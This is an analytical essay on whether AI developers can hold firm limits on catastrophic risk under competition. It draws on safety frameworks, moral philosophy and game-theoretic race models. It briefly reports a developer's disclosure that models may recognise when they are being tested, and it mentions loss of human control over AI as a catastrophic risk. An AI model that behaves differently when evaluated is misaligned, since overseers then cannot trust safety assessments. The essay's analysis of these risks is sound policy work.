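# Can AI developers hold absolute limits on catastrophic risk while competing?

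## What AI developers are asked to rule out

Frontier developers are companies that build AI models at or near the most capable level. Some have said publicly that there are risks they will not take, while competing for the same customers. Competition can make those commitments hard to keep. Suppose a company's testers find that its newly trained model gives real help to someone trying to make a biological weapon, and that the filters meant to block such help still fail too often. Repairing the filters will take about two months, but a rival is three weeks from releasing a model of similar strength. The company can release now and repair the filters while the model is in use, or it can wait and lose customers.

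A *catastrophic risk* is a chance of harm on the scale of mass death, loss of human control over AI, or worse. A model that could help a small group start a pandemic poses such a risk, but one that gives bad tax advice to a million people does not, however much the advice costs them. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which explains how the maker of the Claude models handles such risks, draws the line in about the same place, at existential threats and the destabilisation of global systems.

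Releasing the model anyway would be a *catastrophic-risk trade-off*, a decision to accept some catastrophic risk in return for a benefit. That benefit may be revenue, a lead over the rival, or faster vaccine research with the same model. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, came to AI for medical benefits. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he describes starting out as a biologist in search of treatments. He also writes that good choices can make the risks of AI very small but never zero.

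The rival's progress gives the company a further reason to go ahead. The *marginal-risk argument* holds that a company may proceed because rivals would create most of the risk anyway. In the comments under StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, Roger Dearnaley made a similar argument with numbers. If a company sees an 80% chance of things going right when it moves fast, and only 60% when somebody else does, then stopping alone makes a good outcome less likely. The arithmetic is correct, but the conclusion depends entirely on the two percentages, and the company that wants to go ahead supplies both.

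People who want companies to refuse such bets ask for an *absolute commitment*, a promise not to do something whatever the benefits and whatever rivals do. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, a 30 November 2026 essay by its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, appears to make one. It says OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence, meaning AI well beyond human ability, than lose control of it. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a blog post critical of both OpenAI and Anthropic, objects that the essay sets no numeric threshold, timeline or enforcement body. That objection seems right, because the promise is absolute in its wording but leaves OpenAI to decide what losing control means.

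A *risk limit* is a stated level of risk above which a company must not act and below which it may weigh the risk against the benefits. "No release while the chance of a mass-casualty attack with the model's help is above one in 100,000 a year" is a risk limit. It needs two numbers, one for how bad the harm is and one for how likely it is. Texts from the real debate sometimes lack the second number. Tech Trenches describes a draft bill that Anthropic pitched in Congress, under which the Commerce Department could ask a judge to halt a model only if it posed an imminent risk of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or of damage above a billion dollars. That description gives numbers for the harm but only the word "imminent" for its likelihood.

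Other promises depend on what rivals do. A *competitor-contingent commitment* applies only while rivals meet some condition, such as being behind or keeping comparable safeguards. In the February 2026 version of its policy, Anthropic undertakes to match or exceed its competitors' safety measures, and to delay its own models until it can, provided that every competitor with a comparably powerful model can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. One careless rival is enough to switch that off. An *escape clause* is wording that releases the company in stated circumstances. The same document has Anthropic delaying development as needed when it is ahead, "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". Suppose the model in the opening example were powerful enough for this promise to apply. With a rival three weeks away, the escape clause would probably have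 released the company already. (Anthropic has revised the policy since: Eastern Eye's *Anthropic devoted 80 pages of its IPO filing to warning investors* mentions an update in August.)

### Not training, not releasing, not selling

A company can promise not to train a model, not to release it, or not to sell it for certain uses. People often call all three a "pause", but some require the company to give up more than others, and some are much easier for outsiders to check.

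Pretraining is the first stage of building a large model and the one that uses the most computing power. Anthropic put off the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January 2027, to improve its security and the quality of its alignment, meaning how reliably the model does what its makers intend. A delay at this stage does a developer little immediate harm because existing products stay on sale. The harm comes later, when the next generation of models arrives late, though UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) points out that Anthropic's smaller-scale research continued and will recover part of the lost time. The delay is also the hardest of the three promises to check from outside because, as Tech Trenches observes, nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date or will see the day pretraining begins.

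Holding back a finished model hurts a company sooner, because it has already paid for the training. Dean Ball, a policy writer whom Willison (2026) quoted in June, argues that developers recoup a significant part of that cost in the few months after release, before competition reduces margins, so every week of delay shortens an already short earning period. Anthropic held back a model called Mythos from February to June 2026, and Amodei later wrote that this had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". Outsiders can see whether a model is on sale, but they cannot easily tell whether a company has a finished model it is not selling, or what it does with that model.

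Developers use their models to build the next ones, and a promise not to release a model doesn't rule this out. In its full form, this becomes recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors without human involvement. Anthropic has begun to restrict this internal use separately. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reports an experimental 14-day wait between training a model that advances the frontier and using it for research on making later models more capable. Safety and security research is exempt, and Anthropic itself decides which research counts.

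A developer that refuses certain uses keeps its model on the market but gives up particular customers, some of which can be large. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic files for IPO* reports that the Trump administration wanted Anthropic to remove guardrails in 2026, and that the Pentagon deemed the company a supply chain risk when it refused. Such refusals tend to become public because the customer knows about them and may retaliate. They do much less to prevent loss of control, because the model runs whether or not a given buyer may use it.

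### If-then promises

Developers usually put promises about training and release into a *safety framework*, a published policy setting out which dangerous capabilities the company tests for and which safeguards it requires if it finds them. Anthropic first published its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), in September 2023. The basic promise in a safety framework is that if a model can do X, safeguard Y must be in place before training or release goes ahead.

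The February 2026 text has a case close to the opening example. If a model can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use chemical or biological weapons with catastrophic potential, the text calls for a strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause such harm, either by using the product or by stealing the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model). Anthropic expects this to take filters that users cannot reliably get around, along with precautions against opportunistic theft. For models that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one, the argument has to hold against attackers backed by top-tier states.

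A conditional promise suits a company in competition because it restricts the company little until a model comes near the threshold, and a developer can sign it years before then. It also lets work continue on models that cannot do much harm. But the promise works only if the developer notices when a model has reached the threshold. In the prospectus for its stock market listing, Anthropic told investors that models may recognise when they are being tested, which it called a significant limitation on its ability to assess their safety. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that the company also acknowledged in the prospectus that new models could develop too quickly for it to evaluate and safeguard them. According to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*, the company also said there that it regularly makes judgement calls about whether a model is safe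 enough to release.

The "then" in an if-then commitment can also be a recommendation rather than a promise. In earlier versions, Anthropic promised not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. In the February 2026 text, it presents the strong arguments as recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it cannot commit to following alone. Readers have to check whether a framework contains promises or recommendations, because the tables look much the same.

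### How close the competitors are

Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) estimated that a cutting-edge model costs billions of dollars and counted five companies able to spend that much. In May it described OpenAI and Anthropic as the leaders, with Meta well behind. By the time Anthropic listed in November, Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* was describing Google as a third contender and noting that none of the three had kept the market lead for long.

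Amodei writes in his November essay that the American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. His estimate of the Chinese lag fits the best available measurement reasonably well. Epoch AI, a research institute that combines many tests into one index of capability, finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months.

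Some evidence points to a smaller gap. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reported in June that a Chinese model, GLM-5.2, could match models like Anthropic's Opus 4.8 at carrying out long tasks on their own. That judgement came within days of the model's release and covered only one kind of ability, so it should count for less than the index. Anthropic's paper on American and Chinese prospects for 2028 calls Chinese laboratories "not far behind" in model intelligence but says democracies have a substantial lead in computing power. Epoch AI's figures also show a wide computing gap, with Anthropic spending over ten times as much on computing in one year as the Chinese developers Minimax and Zhipu combined.

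A delay also sets a company back further than it used to. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, worked inside Anthropic from August to October 2026 and found that capability on well-specified tasks was improving about twice as fast as before, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. If that is right, a company that makes no progress for six weeks now falls as far behind as it once would have in about three months.

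More than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the last quarter before its S-1 filing came from models less than six months old, according to Yeni Şafak. A lead of a few months is therefore about as long as the period in which a model earns most of its revenue. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, gives the company's third-quarter revenue as $16.8 billion, or about $1.3 billion a week. If 80% of that depends on recent models, a six-week gap in releases would put roughly $6 billion of sales at risk. This is an upper limit, since many customers would keep paying for the older model.

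Falling behind competitors may have slowed Anthropic's revenue growth, which dropped to 45% in the same quarter from 145% in the quarter before. thezvi links the slowdown to a period when its models were weaker relative to OpenAI's, though he also reports claims that demand is seasonal. Much of Anthropic's spending is fixed. Since late 2025 it has committed at least $417 billion to renting chips and servers, nearly 13 years of revenue at the pace of early 2026, and it owes the money whether or not its models lead.

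These are the conditions for a *race*, a competition in which the reward for being first is large enough to tempt each side to cut safety work. They do not mean that every delay is ruinous. Anthropic's shares rose about 7% on the morning its six-week delay made headlines. The rise is weak evidence because index funds had to buy the stock that same day, but investors evidently did not panic.

### What the evidence can settle

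Whether a company can hold an absolute limit in these conditions is really three questions, and they call for different evidence.

It is an open question whether an absolute limit on catastrophic risk is coherent. If Amodei is right that risk never reaches zero, a ban on taking any catastrophic risk would seem to forbid building powerful models. It might also forbid much else, perhaps including standing aside while a less careful developer builds them. A limit that permits anything has to specify which risks count, and it then starts to resemble a risk threshold with no number attached. This question has to be settled by argument rather than by data on company behaviour.

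Whether a company will keep its limit when this hurts its business is best judged from cases in which it gave up revenue, a customer or a lead that it could have kept. A delay that required no such sacrifice is weak evidence about the next one. Amodei says Anthropic has made such sacrifices at many points, and that it would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi finds no explanation of why Anthropic would notice that AI could not be built safely, or why it would then stop. The doubt about noticing is more troubling, because even a sincere company could fail to notice.

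A limit's credibility also matters, because rivals who think a company will break its promise under pressure have less reason to slow down themselves, even if the promise is sincere. One LessWrong commenter asked whether Anthropic's six-week delay might simply have been a natural break between training runs, and no public record could settle the question. Anthropic's prospectus is better evidence than Amodei's essay. It had disclosed a pretraining delay of more than a month in October, and Tech Trenches, which doubts nearly everything else about the pause, accepts that Anthropic did delay something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk.

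## Whether a ban on risking catastrophe can be absolute

A developer that promises never to risk catastrophe, whatever the benefits, takes an old position in ethics called *moral absolutism*, the view that some kinds of act are wrong however much good they would do. The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe, for instance, thought it always wrong to knowingly punish someone for a crime he did not commit (Huemer, *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, 2010). For an absolutist, such an act is wrong whatever the alternatives, so a judge who punishes an innocent man does wrong even if a crueller judge would otherwise have heard the case.

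*Threshold deontology* also treats some acts as wrong in themselves, but permits them when enough is at stake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* gives the example of a rule against killing an innocent person unless doing so would save at least 1,000 people. People who use *expected-value reasoning* recognise no such prohibitions. For each act, they multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability and add up the results, then choose the act with the highest total.

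Suppose a new model has a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone. That comes to 8,000 deaths on average, as the mathematician Olle Häggström calculates in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (2025). On expected value, the developer may release the model if it can expect to save more than 8,000 lives. A threshold deontologist with the 1,000-to-one rule would require 8 million. If future generations aren't counted, that rule also caps the acceptable risk of killing everyone at 0.1%, because no model can save more than the 8 billion people now alive.

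Häggström doesn't think the 8,000 deaths settle the matter, because decision theorists still dispute how to handle tiny probabilities of enormous losses. Absolutists have a more basic problem: a rule against killing innocent people covers acts that certainly kill, but it doesn't determine whether an act with a one-in-a-million chance of killing is permitted.

### Why an absolute ban needs a number

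A workable ban on risking catastrophe needs a risk limit, such as 1%. An absolute ban on any chance of killing someone would forbid driving a friend to the airport, because the driver might hit a pedestrian. A similar ban on any chance of catastrophe would stop a developer from releasing even a spelling checker. If the ban covered only acts that are certain to cause catastrophe, it would almost never apply, because almost nothing is certain.

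Any such limit looks arbitrary, since it is hard to say why 1% should be right and 2% wrong. Jackson and Smith raised a more serious difficulty in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* (2006). In their example, two skiers are each about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people, and the only way to save each group is to shoot the skier above it. The moral theory in the example permits shooting a murderer but absolutely forbids shooting someone who is causing the avalanche by accident. If the risk limit is 10% and each skier has an 8% chance of being innocent, each shot is permissible on its own. But the chance that at least one skier is innocent is about 15%, so shooting both is forbidden. The theory also seems to allow shooting the skiers with two bullets but not with a single bullet that passes through both.

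AI developers face a long series of such choices. A company with a limit of 1% per decision could make fifty decisions to train or release a model, each with a 0.5% chance of catastrophe, and stay within its limit every time. If the risks are independent, the total chance of catastrophe passes 1% at the third decision and reaches about 22% by the fiftieth (1 − 0.995^50).

The total risk depends heavily on whether the risks from each release are independent. If all fifty models rely on the same safety method, which either works or doesn't, surviving the first release is good evidence that the rest are safe, and the total could stay near 0.5%. But new models bring new abilities, so earlier successes may not carry over. Häggström makes the same point about accumulating risk using a figure from the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who would accept a 2% chance of extinction in exchange for continued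 AI development. If a developer accepted that 2% risk for each release separately, human extinction would be more likely than not after 35 releases.

### Budgets, victims and kinds of act

The obvious fix is to apply the limit to the whole series of decisions. To keep fifty equal risks under a total of 1%, the company would have to hold each one to about 0.02%, or one in 5,000. Huemer objects that a limit on total risk would force the courts to close. Even if juries convicted only when the chance of innocence was a thousandth of the permitted limit, millions of trials would almost certainly send somebody innocent to prison. Such a limit therefore fails where a society has to take the same small risk very often. AI developers make only dozens of these decisions, and could make fewer, so the objection is much weaker in their case.

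Huemer also asks whose risks the budget should include, which is harder to answer. If each company counts only its own, five companies can each take a 1% risk of catastrophe and together expose the same people to a risk of nearly 5%. If each counts every company's risks, one careless company can use up the whole budget and force the careful ones to stop. A government could divide a budget among developers, but a company acting alone cannot.

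Some philosophers would limit the risk to each potential victim instead. A court system is then acceptable as long as no one runs too high a risk of wrongful conviction, even though it will certainly convict some innocent people. This works tolerably for harms that fall on different people each time, but it doesn't help with a catastrophe that kills everyone, because the same 8 billion people bear the risk at every release and each person's risk equals the total risk.

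In *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*, Christian Tarsney accepts that the risks add up but denies that this matters morally. He argues that an absolutist should judge each choice separately and never the series as a whole. He admits that this has an awkward result. If one bullet must hit both skiers or neither, his view forbids the shot, though it would permit two separate ones. His basic argument also sets the limit very high, at a 50% chance of wrongdoing in the simplest cases, although he leaves room for stricter principles. His view removes the contradiction, but the company with fifty decisions still has a 22% chance of killing everyone.

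A different approach caps the value of benefits. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's illustration, saving lives is never worth more than 100 units, however many lives are saved, while killing an innocent person is a harm of 1,000 units. No benefit could then justify more than a 10% risk of killing one. Suppose a catastrophe is also a harm of 1,000 units. Each decision with a 0.5% risk of catastrophe adds five units of expected harm, so after about twenty of them no remaining benefit could justify the next. The cap deals with accumulated risk better than a limit on each decision does, but it is still arbitrary, because someone has to choose the 100 and the 1,000.

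Lee-Stronach, in *Morality, Uncertainty*, proves that this problem affects all theories that judge a risky act only by its own features. No such theory can give a verdict on every act, permit some risks, forbid others that fall short of certainty, and also treat the same risks alike whether they are taken one by one or together. He argues that other kinds of absolutism survive, including some that compare the act with its alternatives. But if the alternatives count, the behaviour of rivals may count too, and a developer's promise would then no longer hold regardless of what rivals do.

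The most promising reply, I think most developers would find, is to ban kinds of act instead of levels of risk.

A company often cannot know how probable a catastrophe is, but it does know whether it has begun pretraining before an outside security audit was complete. A rule against doing so can therefore be absolute without setting a probability threshold. "Never train a model we cannot make safe" is also worded as a ban on an act, but nobody can be certain in advance which models those are, so the company must still decide how much doubt is too much. A ban on intending catastrophe would not require that decision, but it would not restrain any developer, since none intends one.

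There is also a moral reason to apply the ban to conduct. Someone who recklessly endangers another person may have wronged them even if luck prevents any injury. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives this as a reason to doubt that expected values can capture what matters in deontological theories, and cites Tenenbaum's *Action, Deontology, and Risk* as an example of this doubt. On this view, a company that releases an untested model has already done wrong, whatever happens next. But rules about conduct are crude. They will stop some harmless models and allow some dangerous ones that pass every required check.

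### Risks that people have not agreed to

Häggström asks his readers to imagine sitting in a taxi with two close relatives as a canal bridge begins to lift. The driver offers to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. Nearly anyone would refuse. Häggström then compares the driver with Sam Altman deciding whether to release GPT-5, which was unreleased when he wrote. Unlike the driver, Altman had no reliable estimate of the risk, put 8 billion lives at stake instead of four, and had asked almost none of those people first.

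The comparison is weakest on the benefits, as Häggström partly concedes, because five minutes is trivial compared with the good a widely used model might do. OpenAI released GPT-5 that same month and no catastrophe followed. This is evidence against a very high estimate of that release's risk, but a release with a 1% risk of catastrophe would also cause none 99 times in 100.

Consent is the stronger part of his case, though it is hard to say what form it should take. In medicine, each patient has a veto. If each of 8 billion people had a veto over new technology, there would be no new technology, but anything less than a veto leaves some people exposed to a risk they refused. Häggström therefore asks for collective consent, through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*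 (2025) cites a public statement from late 2025 whose signatories set a similar condition. They want superintelligence prohibited until there is broad scientific consensus that developers can build it safely, and "strong public buy-in".

Anyone who drives to work imposes a risk on strangers without asking them. Decker, in *If No One Builds It, Everyone Dies*, uses this example and rightly concludes that risk to others can't by itself be an argument against AI. But drivers are also pedestrians, and most people gain from having roads. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia quotes, would allow exposing a person to a risk only as part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to her advantage. A few companies risking everyone's lives could meet that test only if the benefits reached nearly everyone, and people would still disagree about whether the exchange was worth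 it. Someone with a fatal illness might accept a 2% risk that a healthy parent of young children would refuse.

Developers may also be poor judges of what the public would accept. *Suicidal Compassion* (2026), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, claims that a large fraction of people working on AI lean towards utilitarianism, the view that one should maximise total wellbeing, and that they are far from representative of the wider population. If that is even roughly true, a company cannot treat its staff's agreement as public consent.

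### The cost of waiting

Amodei thinks careful developers can make the risk very small, and he objects to treating AI development as a throw of dice with fixed odds. If a company halved the risk with each new model, starting from 0.5%, the total risk would never exceed 1%, however many models it built. It could then keep developing models and still hold to an absolute limit. But each model is also more capable than the last, so safety methods would have to improve faster than the danger grows. Häggström reports that in 2023 Amodei put the overall risk at 10 to 25%, well above 1%.

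People may also die because superintelligence is delayed. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares developing it to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, since everyone alive today will eventually die and a sufficiently advanced AI might prevent much of that. Suppose a person can expect 40 more years of life without superintelligence and 400 with it. Launching it raises her life expectancy as long as the chance that it kills her is below 90%. Numbers like these help explain why Bostrom concludes that high probabilities of catastrophe are often worth accepting. Under less dramatic assumptions, *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, still finds that risks of a few percent could easily be a rational gamble for humanity.

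Bostrom's calculation counts only people who already exist. In the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he cautions that other important factors would affect which timeline is best overall. His comparison to surgery also doesn't resolve the problem of consent, because surgeons ask their patients before they operate. In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström says he sees accelerationism in Bostrom's paper and in one by Amodei, and calls it abhorrent under present circumstances.

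Even so, the argument from lives lost is weaker against short delays than it first appears. About 60 million people die each year, so if superintelligence ended all death on the day it arrived, a six-week delay would lead to roughly 7 million deaths, a little under 0.1% of the world's population. A delay that cut the chance of extinction by 0.1 percentage points would therefore save more of the people now alive than it would lose, even on that extreme assumption. Bostrom himself recommends, in many cases, moving quickly to the capability and then pausing briefly before full deployment, according to the abstract reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Optimal timing for superintelligence* (2026).

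### If someone else will do it anyway

Under the marginal-risk argument, a company could go ahead even if everything above counted against doing so. The argument takes two forms, and the one that is easy to answer is that the company's own contribution to the total risk is too small to matter. Jonathan Glover discussed this excuse in *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975), with a story about a hundred bandits who raid a village at lunchtime. Each villager has a bowl of a hundred beans. If every bandit takes one bean from every bowl, no bandit makes a noticeable difference to any villager, but the whole village goes hungry. Glover concluded that harms too small to notice still count in proportion to their size, and the same is true of a 0.5% risk that is one in a series of fifty.

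The stronger form is that if this company refuses, a worse one will take its place. Bernard Williams described such a case in *A Critique of Utilitarianism* (1973). George, an unemployed chemist who opposes chemical and biological weapons, is offered a job researching them. If he turns it down, it will go to someone who will do the work with more enthusiasm. If only consequences count, George should apparently accept. Williams thought this reasoning ignored George's integrity, the connection between what a person does and the commitments he lives by. He also thought it ignored the special responsibility each of us has for our own acts.

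Integrity is a good reason for a researcher to resign, but a less convincing reason for a company to stay out of the race. If staying out really raised the chance of extinction by one percentage point, 80 million more people would die, on average, so that the company could keep its integrity. Glover was wary of appeals to integrity for this sort of reason, and preferred to look harder at the consequences of refusing, including the example it sets for other people.

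A hypothetical case with three firms shows why that example matters. Each firm believes that the total risk of catastrophe is 10% if it stays out while the other two carry on, and 9% if it takes part, because its safety research helps everyone a little. If all three held back, the risk would be 1%. Each firm compares 10% with 9% and goes ahead, so the risk is 9%. Each firm's arithmetic is correct, and each can say it lowered the risk by one percentage point. But together they have raised the risk from 1% to 9%, which means 640 million more deaths on average if the catastrophe kills everyone.

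Each firm's mistake is to treat the others' plans as fixed, when those plans depend partly on its own. A firm should ask how likely its refusal is to bring the others along. If that chance is *q*, and the risk stays at 10% when they don't follow, refusing gives an expected risk of 10 minus 9*q* percent. This is lower than the 9% risk of going ahead whenever *q* is above one in nine, or about 11%. So a firm with a better chance than that of starting a joint halt should refuse, based on the same figures it used to justify going ahead.

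The argument is sound, then, for a firm whose rivals would move just as fast without it and would pay no attention if it stopped. A small developer might be in that position, but a market leader usually isn't. Amodei's own strategy, which he calls the Race to the Top, depends on other companies copying Anthropic's good practices, and he says it works best for the leading company. He also accepts that being ahead speeds up the whole field. A company with that much influence can't assume that its refusals would have none. (It might reply that it would lose the influence by leaving the industry, which is fair, but delaying one model does not mean leaving.)

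The figures also need checking. Three firms could all lower the total risk by sharing research, but only one can be the most careful. William Saunders, who worked on alignment at OpenAI for three years, proposes tests in *Principles for the AGI Race* for developers who think they have to race. He asks them to find out how close their rivals are, estimate how much worse a rival's victory would be, seriously try to negotiate, and write down the conditions under which they would stop. A firm that has done none of this has no good basis for estimating the risk at 9% rather than 11%.

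### Firm rules for people under pressure

Saunders thinks that people who calculate whether a large risk is justified are likely to get it wrong, though he doesn't claim that a correct calculation could never justify one. They may be biased, misinformed or influenced by colleagues, and those who have spent years building something find it hard to think critically about its dangers. He therefore looks for rules that would still give good results if the person following them were mistaken.

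One of his rules is that developers should impose significant risks on others only with overwhelming evidence of net benefit. Benefits 1.1 times as large as the harms would not be enough, because a small error in the estimate could reverse the conclusion, but benefits ten times as large might be. He wants independent reviewers to check the case, and people without a financial interest to take part in the decision. He thinks a one-in-1,000 risk of ending the world is probably too high for a single decision. He could accept the first nuclear test in 1945 because physicists had calculated that it would not ignite the atmosphere, but he doubts that anyone can make an equally solid calculation about AI.

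Saunders's experience at OpenAI shows how exceptions enter a safety policy. The first draft of the company's safety framework did not specify whether it would release models in its highest risk category, "Critical", which covered systems that could endanger humanity as a whole. Saunders recalls a senior executive asking, in effect, whether he couldn't imagine a situation in which he would want to release one. He and several colleagues argued for a commitment, and OpenAI agreed not to release models in its top two categories unless it could first reduce the risk. This is one former employee's account. But almost any clever person can imagine such a situation, so the executive's question is a poor basis for policy.

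Money adds to the pressure. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who joined Anthropic, writes in *Leaving Open Philanthropy going to Anthropic* that he will try to stay financially comfortable even if the company's shares lose value, but he recognises that his incentives may still be distorted. A reader replied that someone judging whether training should continue should not stand to lose huge sums if it stops.

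A firm rule can do better than case-by-case judgement, as a rough example shows. Suppose a company is tempted to break its limit on twenty occasions, and an exception is justified on two of them. Its managers recognise both, but under pressure they also talk themselves into exceptions on six of the other eighteen. With a firm rule, the company would forgo the two good exceptions and avoid the six bad ones. It would be better off with the rule unless a justified exception gains more than three times what a mistaken one loses. A justified exception will seldom gain that much when a mistake might be a catastrophe and waiting means losing a few months of sales.

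The balance changes if waiting could also allow a catastrophe, for instance by letting a much more reckless developer take the lead. A company that takes this possibility seriously can write an exception into its rule beforehand, specifying what evidence is required and which outside body must agree. The rule is still firm if the managers who want the exception cannot grant it themselves.

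## What formal models say about restraint in a race

A company with a strict rule still loses something whenever it holds back, and how much it loses depends on what its rivals do at the same time. Game theory studies such choices. The simplest game that fits AI developers has two firms, each of which can either restrain itself, by keeping a model back until its safeguards work, or race. If both restrain themselves, each gets a payoff of 6. If both race, each gets 3, because they share the market much as they would if both held back but face a higher risk of catastrophe. A firm that races alone gets 8 and leaves the other with 1. The payoffs include everything a firm cares about, including its own survival. In each cell below, the firm's payoff comes first and its rival's second.

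| | Rival restrains itself | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Firm restrains itself | 6, 6 | 1, 8 |
| Firm races | 8, 1 | 3, 3 |

If the firm expects its rival to hold back, racing yields 8 and restraint yields 6. If it expects its rival to race, racing yields 3 and restraint yields 1. It should therefore race in either case, and so should its rival, which leaves both with 3 when they could have had 6. This is the prisoner's dilemma. Mutual racing is its only *Nash equilibrium*, a set of choices from which no player can gain by changing its own choice alone. This can happen even if neither firm is greedy or careless. Agreeing beforehand to hold back doesn't help much, since each firm would gain by breaking the agreement.

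Now suppose racing alone yields only 5, perhaps because customers distrust a model released too early. A firm that expects its rival to hold back does better by holding back too (6 against 5), while one that expects its rival to race should still race (3 against 1). Mutual restraint is now an equilibrium, and so is mutual racing. If the firm thinks its rival will hold back with probability *q*, restraint yields 6*q* + (1 − *q*) on average and racing yields 5*q* + 3(1 − *q*). Restraint is at least as good when *q* is 2/3 or more. A firm that is 60% confident that its rival will hold back should therefore race, even though both firms would be better off if neither raced.

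*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) names five factors that make cooperation between AI companies more likely, and each corresponds to a number in this game. High trust is a high *q*. Shared upside is the 6 that each firm gets when both hold back. Low exposure means a firm loses little by holding back alone, which raises the 1. Low advantage means a firm gains little by racing alone, as when the 8 becomes a 5. Shared downside means a race hurts both firms, which lowers the 3.

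When the payoff from racing alone is 5, shifting any of the four payoffs one point in favor of restraint lowers the trust required from two-thirds to one-half. When the payoff from racing alone is 8, trust makes no difference, because a firm certain of its rival's restraint would still race. Measures that build trust between companies can therefore work only when the payoff from racing alone is lower than the payoff from mutual restraint.

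Whether the real payoff is closer to 8 or to 5 depends on how much a company gains by being first. Askell and colleagues, who all worked at OpenAI when they wrote, list some of the gains, such as customers who find switching a nuisance and early access to scarce chips and researchers. But a company that comes later can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes, and some business scholars think the advantages of coming later are often larger. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) finds that, in theory, companies may deploy too early in order to be first or wait too long in order to learn from rivals' experiments. Anthropic's dependence on models less than six months old suggests that being late is a serious disadvantage. However, no company has kept the market lead for long, so being first is evidently not decisive yet.

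### How rivals affect the risk

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability level, drawn at random between zero and some maximum, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, its AI has a 70% chance of succeeding and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team's *enmity* is how much it minds losing, which is 0 if it doesn't care who wins and 1 if it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

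Two teams with an enmity of 1 and a maximum capability of 2 both choose complete safety if neither knows anything about capabilities, including its own, so there is no risk of disaster. The formulas give a 33% risk if each team knows only its own capability, and a 42% risk if each knows both teams' capabilities. With five teams, the risk is 60% when no team knows any capability and about 67% in the other two cases.

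In this model, knowledge of rivals' capabilities is dangerous because the leader can work out how far it can cut safety and still win. When capabilities are public, the leading team's safety level equals its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1, which is complete safety. If enmity is 1, a team ahead by 0.1 chooses a safety level of 0.1, which means a 90% chance of disaster, while a team ahead by 1 has no need to cut safety at all. Since American frontier developers are rarely more than a few months apart, they would be close to the dangerous end of this range.

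Some of these results reverse under other assumptions. If teams know only their own capabilities, and capability matters much more than cutting corners, adding teams lowers the risk because only weak teams cut corners, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others. When enmity is low and capability matters little, it can be safer for teams to know each other's capabilities than to know only their own.

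A more serious limitation is that the modeled race happens once, and only the winner's safety matters. Real developers sell their AI systems at the same time, and any one of them might cause a catastrophe. The model in Polborn's *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (2025) fits this better. Each player chooses how loosely to restrict its own technology. If a player's restrictions are looser than some threshold, which nobody knows in advance, its technology causes a catastrophe that hits everyone. Otherwise, the players compete for a prize, and those with looser restrictions are more likely to win it.

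Polborn proves that all players adopt the same level of restriction in any pure-strategy equilibrium, meaning one in which nobody chooses at random. Suppose one company restricts its model more tightly than its loosest rival does. Relaxing its restrictions to the rival's level would improve its chance of winning without adding any risk, because the loosest model alone determines whether a catastrophe happens. The company therefore relaxes them, even if it fears catastrophe far more than its rival does. This is the marginal-risk argument in mathematical form, and under Polborn's assumptions it is correct for every company except the loosest.

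The common level then depends only on the most reckless player, the one that values winning most relative to avoiding catastrophe. Everyone racing without restrictions is always an equilibrium, and it becomes the only one if a small advantage is decisive enough. Even players who care much more about surviving than about winning can end up taking a very large risk. In Polborn's numerical example, players value winning only a tenth as much as avoiding catastrophe. With two players, the risk of catastrophe in the best equilibrium is about 7% when looser restrictions help moderately, and about 42% when the setting for how decisive they are is ten times higher.

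With five players instead of two, the same formula gives about 4.5% and 32%. Polborn finds that two is the worst number of competitors as long as nobody values winning more than surviving. He argues that this is because relaxing restrictions slightly is less likely to win the prize when there are many rivals, while dying is just as bad however many others die. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, by contrast, extra teams usually make things worse.

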